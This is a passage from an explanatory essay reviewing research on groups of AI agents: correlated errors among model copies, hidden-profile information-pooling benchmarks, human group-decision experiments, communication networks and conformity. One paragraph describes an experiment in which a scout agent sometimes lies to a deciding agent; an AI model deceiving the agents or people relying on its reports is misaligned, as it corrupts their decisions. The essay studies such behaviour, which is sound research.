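Here c sets the level of the correlation and β sets how fast it falls as the group grows. If β is 0, the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. At β = 0.25, for example, doubling the effective number takes about sixteen times as many agents. If β is 1 or above, the effective number grows in proportion to the group.

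A small pilot is enough to estimate both parameters. The tester runs groups of two, three and five agents on at least 200 tasks and calculates the entropy H of each group's final answers, in bits. If all the agents agree, 2^H is 1, and if all their answers differ, it is N, the number of agents. The tester divides 2^H by N, averages the result over the tasks and fits the curve. For three model families, this method predicted the effective number in groups of 7 to 30 with average errors between 5.5% and 11.9%.

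However, the worked example in the paper's appendix is inconsistent. It lists efficiencies (N_eff / N) of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for groups of two, three and five, but the reported fit to those values (c = 0.57, β = 0.014) gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31. Anyone using the method should check the prediction against at least one larger group.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested their full set of group sizes, up to 30 agents, on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They also ran narrower tests on a larger Qwen model, a reasoning model and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The tasks were difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), arithmetic word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In the debate condition, agents read each other's answers and revised their own twice, while in the self-correction condition each agent reread only its own answer.

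The paper also calculates the effective number in two ways. Answer diversity is the 2^H measure, which needs no answer key. Correctness redundancy uses the correlation between agents' right-or-wrong results. The table shows both for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The last effective number in it is calculated from the correlations the paper reports.

| Task | Condition | Effective number, from answers | Effective number, from correctness | Vote accuracy |
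|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 57.9% |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 1.2 | 1.1 | 58.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 1.8 | 1.1 | 26.4% |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 6.1 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| GPQA | Debate | 1.2 | 1.1 | 31.8% |
| GPQA | Self-correction | 1.3 | 1.2 | 31.3% |

On GSM-Hard, agents that didn't talk to each other gave more than three times as many effectively different answers as agents that debated, but their votes were not reliably more accurate. Most of the extra variety came from different wrong numbers. Answer diversity can therefore greatly overstate how much evidence a group holds. It can also understate it, because agents that all agree on the right answer get a score of 1. When five copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B debated, their effective number was 1.02, but much of that agreement was harmless because the model alone was already right on 87%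 of the questions.

Little of this correlation comes from the copies talking to each other. On MMLU-Hard, the correlation between their results was already 0.96 before the copies had read anything from each other.

### When people see each other's estimates

The same concern about conversation had come up in experiments on people. In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing had 144 students in Zurich estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers converged, but the group's combined estimate did not become meaningfully more accurate. The participants also grew more confident.

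Simon Farrell replied that social influence had nonetheless helped the individuals, whose own estimates became more accurate on average. Both findings can be true because of an identity:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170. Their average is 110. If they hear each other's guesses and move to 100, 110 and 120, the average is still 110, but the average individual error falls from 37 to 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one person's guess or the group's average will be used. Lorenz and colleagues replied that better individual estimates can coexist with collective tunnel vision, since a decision-maker who sees three similar guesses has less reason to suspect that their average is too high.

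The experiment is good evidence that agreement after discussion shouldn't raise our confidence much. It is weaker evidence that discussion is useless, because the participants saw only numbers and couldn't give reasons. A sound reason could move a group towards the member who is right. The result also depends on who can see whose estimates.

### Mixing models and mixing prompts

If shared training causes the correlation, a team of different models should do better than a team of copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using three small models, seven benchmarks and teams of 2 to 16 agents. The agents in a team were either identical or differed in persona (such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician"), in model, or in both persona and model. The table gives average accuracy under majority voting.

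| Team | Best accuracy at any size | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 65.5% | 16 |
| Different personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 2 |

Copies of a model can differ only in persona, as in the second row, where the advantage was half a point. Personas helped more when the models were also mixed. With 16 calls in both cases, giving a mixed-model team different personas raised its average voting score across the seven benchmarks from about 74% to 78%.

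The finding that two different agents match sixteen identical ones is poor evidence that pooling helps. If two agents vote and a coin flip settles ties, the expected accuracy of the vote is exactly the average of their separate accuracies. A two-agent vote that beats sixteen copies must therefore have had better agents, unless ties were settled by a method better than chance. Having better agents is easy in this comparison because the score for identical agents is an average over teams built from each of the three models, including the weakest, and sixteen copies of the best model would have been harder to beat.

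Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested teams that mixed three models. Mixing raised the effective number of agents in a 30-agent debate only from 1.1 to 1.3 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.8 to 2.3 on GSM-Hard. The mixed team was more accurate than the Qwen team on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%) but less accurate on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%), although the mixed teams were tested on fewer questions. Adding a weaker model can lower both the correlation between agents and the team's accuracy.

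Varying the prompt is easier than changing the model. Yu and colleagues gave copies differently structured instructions, for example to solve a problem by algebra or by estimation. The correlation between the copies' errors fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 16% on average across all 60. This raised the effective number of independent agents among eight copies by about 0.3 and left the accuracy of their vote almost unchanged.

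### Division of labour among identical copies

All these measurements give every agent the same question. A low effective number on such a test means that voting among the copies will soon stop helping and that their agreement is weak evidence. The copies may still achieve more together than one could alone. Suppose an archive has ten thousand pages and each of a hundred copies reads a hundred of them. Even if the copies are perfectly correlated, so that any two would make the same mistakes on the same page, together they can find facts that one copy wouldn't have time to reach. This is how the copies in He and colleagues' document test could beat pass@n so easily. Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately excluded such cases by giving all their agents the same role and no tools.

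Correlated errors still matter when copies divide the work, because they make it harder for one copy to catch another's mistakes. If the model misreads a certain kind of table, every copy that reads one will misread it, and a copy that checks their notes will probably accept the mistake. A tester can measure this by planting errors the model tends to make and errors it doesn't, then comparing how many of each the checking copy catches.

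## Whether the group uses facts that only some members hold

Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, but a developer can give each copy different facts. If a task requires combining those facts, copies working separately will rarely solve it, however many there are. Psychologists devised such a task for human groups in the 1980s, and AI researchers have since adopted it.

### A hidden profile

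In a hidden profile, the facts every member knows favour a wrong option, but pooling the facts that only individual members know reveals the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built one in which four agents choose a refuge in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks like the worst choice because it offers only a school with no privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, leaving only the driveway. Each agent also has one private fact.

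| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The river has nearly reached the bridge, so the water from the dam will flood it. The fire has stopped the truck on its way to the tunnel, so the tunnel route is probably closed too. That leaves only North Hill. None of the four facts rules out a route on its own, and the agent that knows about the river has little reason to mention it, since a high river matters only to someone who also knows about the dam.

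Extra attempts are little help here. An agent working alone usually picks the wrong option, and so do most of its copies, so adding voters only makes a majority for the wrong option more certain. If a lone agent is right 5% of the time, six attempts include a right answer about 26% of the time, and nothing in the answers shows which one it is. A group that is usually right must therefore have moved facts between its members. (Pass@n needs some care on these tasks, because lucky guesses count. Six agents guessing at random among three options would include the right one 91% of the time.)

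It is useful to know how much of the possible improvement a group achieves:

share of the gap closed = (score after discussion − score before) / (score with all the facts − score before).

A value of 0 means discussion added nothing, and 1 means the group did as well as a member who had every fact from the start.

### The human record

The method comes from Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, meaning he had more attributes that other students had rated as desirable. In some groups every member read all the information, while in others each member read only part of it, which made B look better. The table shows one version of the split, without the neutral facts.

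| Candidate | All facts (positive / negative) | Facts each member saw (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 4 | 4 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with split facts, only 18% did, although the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. When the facts were split as in the table, discussion lowered the share of individuals who preferred A from 25% to 20% and raised support for B from 61% to 75%. All seven split-fact groups that chose A started with at least two members who preferred him.

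A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. If this is an odds ratio, as is usual in such analyses, groups that would be right 80% of the time with full information would be right about 33% of the time with split facts.

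Recent groups do about as well. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss faculty candidates in an online chat, and told them exactly how to identify the best one. All three members chose correctly in 32.6% of unaided groups, which on average mentioned only 1.7 of the six private facts about the right candidate. Other groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early favourites without knowing the answer. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of those groups.

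Stasser and Titus explain groups' failure to use private facts partly by chance. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much private information the group discussed.

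Pooling facts isn't always enough for people to reach the right answer. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information and then a transcript of a discussion that revealed every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the right answer. The researchers suggest that people judge new facts in light of the preference they have already formed.

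Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues' *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* tested 135 groups of three and found that groups decided better when members began with different preferences. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from dividing initial support between two wrong candidates, so it isn't clear that every kind of disagreement helps. This is a concern for copies, which will usually start with the same wrong preference if they read the same misleading facts.

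### AI groups on the same task

HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li, Naito and Shirado, contains 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if agents with every fact were right at least 80% of the time and agents with partial facts were right at most 20% of the time. Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% and closed 59% of the gap, while GPT-5 Nano closed none of it.

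On the three tasks that they wrote themselves, they also tested people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts but worse at assembling those facts. Three tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

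To find out where the groups failed, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On a sample of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, these models could evidently use the facts once they had them. Just asking agents to share everything was much less effective, and brought GPT-4.1 to 46.7% on the three handwritten tasks.

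Under a milder rule, each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents weighed the evidence and voted. This also raised accuracy, to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested. The size of these improvements is uncertain because the starting scores are oddly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark but 17.3% on this sample, even though most of the sample was chosen at random. The high scores after disclosure are therefore more informative than the increase.

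In HiddenBench, larger groups also gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The larger groups may have had harder tasks, since the two group sizes were tested on different tasks, with only seven for groups of three and five for groups of seven.

A stronger model has since done much better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four voters tossing coins would give the right option at least three votes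 31% of the time, so groups of most models did about as well as chance or worse.

Anthropic concludes that performance rises with model intelligence. The Claude results fit this, but they show one model far ahead of the others, which is weak evidence for a general trend. On HiddenBench, the GPT-5 models also did not clearly outperform the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Anthropic doesn't report what independent agents would have scored at the same cost, though this matters less than usual when the facts are split among agents.

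### Passing on facts and passing on conclusions

He and colleagues ran groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents on HiddenBench and varied what the agents could send each other. The table shows each group's accuracy, how many independent agents could have run on the tokens it used, and pass@n at that token budget.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Equivalent agents | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
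| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| All facts, with comments attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Their own private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |
| All facts with comments, plus forwarding | 97.2% | 6.0 | 64.4% |
| Nothing (one agent with every fact, equal budget) | 94.2% | | |

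Forwarding facts was far more accurate than debating and used fewer resources. A conclusion leaves out most of the information behind it. If agent 1 in the emergency recommends East Town, nobody can infer that the river is high. Four such recommendations also look like four pieces of evidence, although they all rest on the same shared facts. A reader who receives the fact itself can combine it with other facts that the sender has never seen.

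An agent can give good reasons for its choice and still leave out facts the group needs. It will naturally mention the facts that led to its choice, and in a hidden profile those are mostly the misleading ones. The river level played no part in the choice of East Town, so an honest explanation would omit it.

Comments can also mislead an agent that has all the facts. He and colleagues describe a case in which another member's argument led such an agent to the wrong answer, while forwarded facts led all four members to the right one. But the best score in the table came from a group that exchanged both facts and comments, so argument seems risky mainly when it replaces the facts.

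Forwarding had two advantages that real groups may lack. Agents followed a rule that specified which facts to send, whereas debaters had to realise that others didn't have the same facts. Just telling debaters that the facts were split raised the two-round score from 68.8% to 78.2%. The software also copied facts word for word and rejected anything that wasn't one of the task's facts, so no agent could misreport what it knew.

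Another Anthropic experiment shows why this protection matters. An agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that accepts every message will do badly on this test, even though it will do well on an ordinary hidden profile. A more demanding test would therefore include a few false facts, so that a group has to consider new evidence without accepting all of it.

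### Training on the group's own messages

Groups can also learn to share facts that only some members hold. He and colleagues had the 27B model write 1,500 new hidden profiles and kept the 697 that agents could solve only by pooling facts, using 501 for training and 196 for testing. A group of agents worked on the training tasks, and a program kept each opening message that stated all of its author's private facts and took no position on the answer. They then trained the model on those messages. For a second generation, they sampled four opening messages from each member and kept the shortest that passed the check. The training never used the right answers.

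The table shows how far groups scored above or below the pass@n of untrained agents, in percentage points.

| Model | Untrained | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 | −2.8 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.9 | +20.1 | +28.4 |

Part of this could come from the extra training alone. To check, He et al. trained a 9B control on messages from the untrained model. The second generation beat this control by 19.2 points, and by 11.5 points on average when they repeated the training four more times. The 27B model's second improvement came from shorter messages and left accuracy unchanged.

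The agents learned to share facts, but they didn't get noticeably better at reasoning from them. In a version with longer debates, a 9B agent given all the facts scored 92.7% before the first round of training and 92.6% after it. But on problems that the agents could solve alone when given all the facts, the group's accuracy when the facts were split among its members rose by 17.7 points.

In a longer run with four 9B agents, accuracy on 200 hidden profiles rose from 50.9% to 88.6% over five generations. The researchers also used those tasks to choose among candidate models, which biases the final score upward. But each generation beat the previous one on fresh tasks, and these gains add up to about 40 points, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Agents working alone stayed below 18%. However, the answer key was the untrained model's own consensus when it had every fact,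 so the scores measure agreement with that model.

He and colleagues report similar progress on two other tasks, but these results are weaker evidence about groups. On planning problems that every agent could see in full, the group improved from 61.3% to 95.0%, but a single agent's final plan also improved, from 42.3% to 77.3%. They did not compare these results with those of agents trained on their own separate work. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, six generations raised the score from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. Training on games from one fixed generation raised it only to about 2.9, so the repeated training helped, but the group still played badly.

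### When one agent could have read everything

HiddenBench splits facts among the agents artificially. The emergency task has eleven short facts, and any current model could read them all at once. A high score on a hidden profile therefore shows that a group can pool facts the experimenter chose to divide, and a low score shows that it would fail to use facts that really were spread out. Neither score shows whether the group can do something that one well-informed agent can't.

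Facts are sometimes split among group members outside experiments too. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which found that different agencies each had clues to the attacks and that a culture of restricting information kept those clues apart. Copies of a model could be similarly divided if they worked for different clients or had different security permissions, but the rules that keep their facts apart might also forbid them from sharing those facts. If one organisation owns all the copies and data, it can usually give all the data to one agent.

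The more general reason is volume. In DocSweep, the document test mentioned earlier, the researchers assigned roles to the group that scored 93.0%. Four agents that organised themselves scored 20.0%, barely above pass@n, because they kept opening the same documents. They scored 86.1% when given a prompt, written by the model itself, that divided up the reading.

Separate agents did badly on DocSweep partly because of how He and colleagues chose its 128 questions. They kept a question only if an agent limited to 12 actions failed it in at least three of four attempts and a reader that opened every relevant document could answer it. A single agent with enough actions could therefore answer every question.

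Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities is closer to real work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The separate agents had to look in the core code, and about half of the 266 were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number per token.

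The code was far too long for one agent to read comfortably, but coordination gave no clear advantage on the part that both methods searched. One likely reason is that most flaws can be found without knowing what another agent has found. Agents need to pool what they know when the material is too large for one agent and the important facts depend on each other, as the facts about the river and the dam do. A flaw that arises only when two distant modules interact, each of which looks harmless alone, would be a natural hidden profile. A tester would still have to give one agent the same budget and deadline to show that finding the flaw required a group.

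## How communication structure changes the score

In the HiddenBench results, the same four copies scored anywhere from 37% to 97%, depending on what they sent each other. A collective's score therefore holds only for the way it was organised. The score also depends on who can write to whom, and when. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1940s, and their conflicting results help explain what happens in groups of AI agents.

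### Wheels and circles

Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, proposed describing a group by the channels that link its members. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) tested the idea on groups of five students, who sat around a partitioned table and passed notes through slots. He blocked some of the slots to create four networks. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours, while in the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth, the hub. The chain and the Y were more centralized than the circle but less so than the wheel.

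Each student had a card with five symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group solved the problem once everyone knew which symbol it was. A group of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages, n − 1 to bring all the information to one person and n − 1 to send out the answer. For five people the minimum is eight, whichever of the four networks they use.

A structure that needs few messages can still be slow. If a person can send only one message per step, the hub of a five-person wheel receives four cards in the first step and then needs four more steps to send out the answer, which makes eight messages in five steps. Five people who can all write to each other could finish in three steps, but they would have to send more than eight messages. AI groups face the same trade-off between tokens and time.

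Five groups worked in each network and solved 15 problems each. The wheel groups needed few messages, were well organised and had a clear leader at the hub. The circle groups sent many messages, worked erratically and had no leader, although their members enjoyed the work more. Leavitt attributed these differences to how independently each position let a member act.

A communication network can lower a group's score by limiting what the best procedure can achieve, or by making that procedure harder to find. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon separated these effects in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). They found that restrictions hurt groups mainly by making it harder to get organised, and that the network made little difference once a group had found an efficient procedure. An AI group may likewise score poorly because its network limits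 what it can achieve, or because the agents have all the channels they need and use them badly.

### Fast networks and slow networks

Leavitt's students only had to collect facts, but when a group has to search for a good solution, fast communication can worsen the result. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that copied more successful neighbours. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first and worse in the long run.

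To see why, suppose a group can design a product in two ways. Early attempts at the first design score 60 points, and it can reach 70 at best. Early attempts at the second score only 40, but it can reach 100. If everyone can see everyone else's results, they all switch to the first design immediately and end up at 70. If results spread slowly, someone far from the first success has time to improve the second design from 40 to 80, and the others then copy it.

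People didn't behave as the simulation predicted. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the best spot on a map. The map had features that should have favoured slow networks, yet the fast networks did better. Mason and Watts traced this to how people divided their effort between copying and exploring, which depended on the network, whereas Lazer and Friedman had given their agents a fixed copying rule.

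Other experiments found that slower communication helped. In *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, Brackbill found that less efficient networks improved collective performance on complex problems. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) compared fully connected groups with partly connected groups of the same size. In the fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful members and soon took similar approaches. The partly connected groups kept using several approaches and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

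In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied the timing of communication instead. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. In some groups, members always saw each other's routes, in some they never did, and in some they saw them intermittently. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact had a high average and also found the best route about as often as people working alone.

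The difficulty of the task explains part of the conflict. Copying the leader saves time and has no downside when every improvement leads towards the same best solution, but early copying can trap the group in a mediocre solution when good ones lie in several unconnected places. The deadline also matters, because the fast network led at first in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, so a short experiment might end before the slow network overtakes it.

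Copying behaviour may explain more. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which slow networks did better when agents copied their best contact, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. A single early success can draw in agents that copy their best contact, while agents that copy the most common solution wait until several contacts have adopted it.

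We therefore can't choose the best network for AI agents from the human experiments alone. A tester would also need to know how the task is built and how the model responds to other agents' answers. The experiments do suggest that agents should share facts early, which does no harm, but hold back their proposed solutions for a while, because a plausible one can end the search.

### Five organisations on six kinds of work

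*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of AI organisations. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group, which Kim and Liu (2026) describe in a summary for Google of the same title. In an independent group, agents work separately and the software combines their results at the end. A centralised group, like Leavitt's wheel, has a coordinator that delegates work and assembles the results. In a decentralised group, the agents all talk to each other. A hybrid group has both a coordinator and direct contact between workers. The groups normally had three working agents.

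The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an organisation and a benchmark. The April 2026 version covers 260, using nine models and six benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks, averaged across models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
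| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |

The centralised group did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while the independent group did 70% worse on PlanCraft. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the groups scored 0.3% below the single agent, which obscures these large differences.

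The transcripts help explain the extremes. Agents can easily divide a question about a merger, with one reading the news, another reading the company's official filings and a third studying the effect on operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, place the blocks and then craft the wall, and each step depends on the one before. The centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

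The independent group in these results is weaker than the independent baseline used so far, because the software joined the agents' answers together without a vote. Beating it therefore does not demonstrate an interaction gain.

The token budgets also look unequal, although Kim and colleagues set out to match them. Single agents and centralised groups completed about the same share of tasks overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the groups' gain on financial analysis may therefore come from the extra tokens. Their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against them, because they lost despite a larger budget.

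Organisation also matters within a single kind of work. In the table, teamwork only slightly reduces performance on software repair, but Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### Can anyone predict the best organisation?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts a system's score from the language model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. The statistical model's predictions identified the best of the five organisations in 87% of configurations not used to fit it, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random.

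That figure is the same in both versions, but much else weakened as the data grew. The share of variation in scores that the model explains in held-out configurations fell from 51% to 37%, or to 41% with a different measure of ability. Kim and colleagues reported in the first version that the model accurately predicted scores on benchmarks it had not seen, but in the latest version they describe such predictions as a challenge. They also reported that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold. They now explain that this number refers to extra work caused by errors, as estimated from transcripts. The rate of failed tasks rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

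The 87% applies to new configurations on familiar benchmarks. An appendix contains a harder test, on web research with three models newer than those used to fit the statistical model. For all three, the statistical model predicted that the hybrid group would score highest, at 56%.

| Model | One agent | Hybrid group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
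| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

The prediction was wrong every time. For GPT-5.2, the recommended organisation did worse than a single agent. The table also shows that single-agent scores can be misleading. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3.0 Pro by nine points when each worked alone, but trailed by two when each used the best organisation tested for it. With at most 100 tasks, the two-point gap could be chance.

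The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), focuses mainly on a threshold. Once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks, adding more agents is unlikely to help. The rule was right in 15 of the 16 configurations used to check it, and Kim, Gu and colleagues now call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

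The threshold has weaker statistical support than Kim and colleagues suggest. They cite a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a result this strong would arise by chance only four times in a thousand if there were no effect. But that value belongs to a different term, which shows that models with high single-agent scores tend to score well in general. The term that measures whether groups help less as the single agent improves has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks, which is six.

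Chance can produce the same pattern, because each check used only 20 tasks and its result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A model that does well alone by luck will tend to look as if teamwork hurts it, and one that does badly by luck will tend to look as if teamwork helps. The office tasks also don't fit the pattern, since a single agent completed 63% of them and the decentralised group still did slightly better.

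### When copies choose their own organisation

A tester can let the agents organise themselves instead of predicting the best organisation. He et al. gave each of four identical agents private facts from HiddenBench. Each agent could read one message or give that allowance to another agent. An agent that collected enough allowances could read every fact and become a hub.

Groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents formed a hub in about a third of runs without being told to. Letting the agents transfer allowances raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The table compares this with other ways of organising the same agents. The last column gives each group's token budget as an equivalent number of independent agents.

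| Who organised the group | Accuracy | Equivalent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no transfers allowed) | 49.6% | 20.3 |
| The agents | 67.7% | 21.3 |
| The agents, after a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 |
| The researchers, who appointed a hub | 86.3% | 11.3 |
| The model, in a prompt written beforehand | 87.9% | 9.2 |

The hubs probably account for most of the 18 points. He and colleagues report that a hub answers about as well as a single agent that has every fact, and that agent scored 94%. If a third of the groups went from 50% to 94%, the average would rise by about 15 points.

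The groups spent around two thirds of their tokens organising themselves, mostly negotiating who should give an allowance to whom, and otherwise waiting for the hub. That is why they beat the majority vote but not pass@n at the same token budget. Appointing a hub in advance halved the tokens spent on organising and improved accuracy, much as Guetzkow and Simon would have expected. The channels were the same, but the group no longer had to work out how to use them.

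He and colleagues then capped the allowances so that no agent could read everything. The agents built relays, in which some of them each read a few facts and passed on what they learned. Accuracy rose from 57.1% without relays to 68.9% with them. A relay system the researchers designed reached 80.2% with about a quarter of the tokens.

These structures can fairly be called emergent, but the rules strongly suggested them. Because an agent could give its reading allowance to a colleague, forming a hub took little invention. Given only the rules, the model described the same structure when it wrote instructions for its own group. Hubs also work well on HiddenBench because an agent with all the facts can usually answer. A quite different structure might work better on a problem that requires several lines of search.

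Under the same rules, four of the other five models, including a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, never formed a hub. The fifth, gpt-oss-120b, transferred allowances in 37% of runs but formed hubs in fewer than 5%, and any gain was no larger than chance could explain. A tester who tried only these five models might have concluded that transfers are useless.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A group also has to settle on an answer. Language models are often good at agreeing, which is easy to mistake for collective intelligence.

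*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which Giordano De Marzo and colleagues measured AI agents' tendency to follow the majority. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree, and neither option was right. Most of the ten models tested still tended to pick the more popular option, and whole populations often became unanimous.

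All the models followed the same law, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet line up. In its standard form, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the share of agents that currently favour A minus the share that favour B, tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose 60% favour A, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 69%, so the majority grows until about 98% agree. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the majority melts away. The tipping point is at β = 1.

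The pull toward consensus weakens as groups get larger, which limits how many agents can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus with 1,000 agents, the largest population tested. More capable models could generally reach consensus in larger groups.

These limits apply to agreement on something arbitrary, such as a common file format, where any choice works if everybody makes it. They don't show that a thousand agents can solve a problem together, and De Marzo doesn't claim they do. On a question with a right answer, the same pull could make a group worse. If 60% of the copies start with the same wrong answer and β is 2, nearly all of them will end up with it.

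A tester can separate agreement from accuracy by using questions with known answers and controlling what the other agents appear to believe. The tester might show an agent a majority for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. An agent that follows both majorities equally often is only conforming, while one that follows the right majority more often is also judging the answers.

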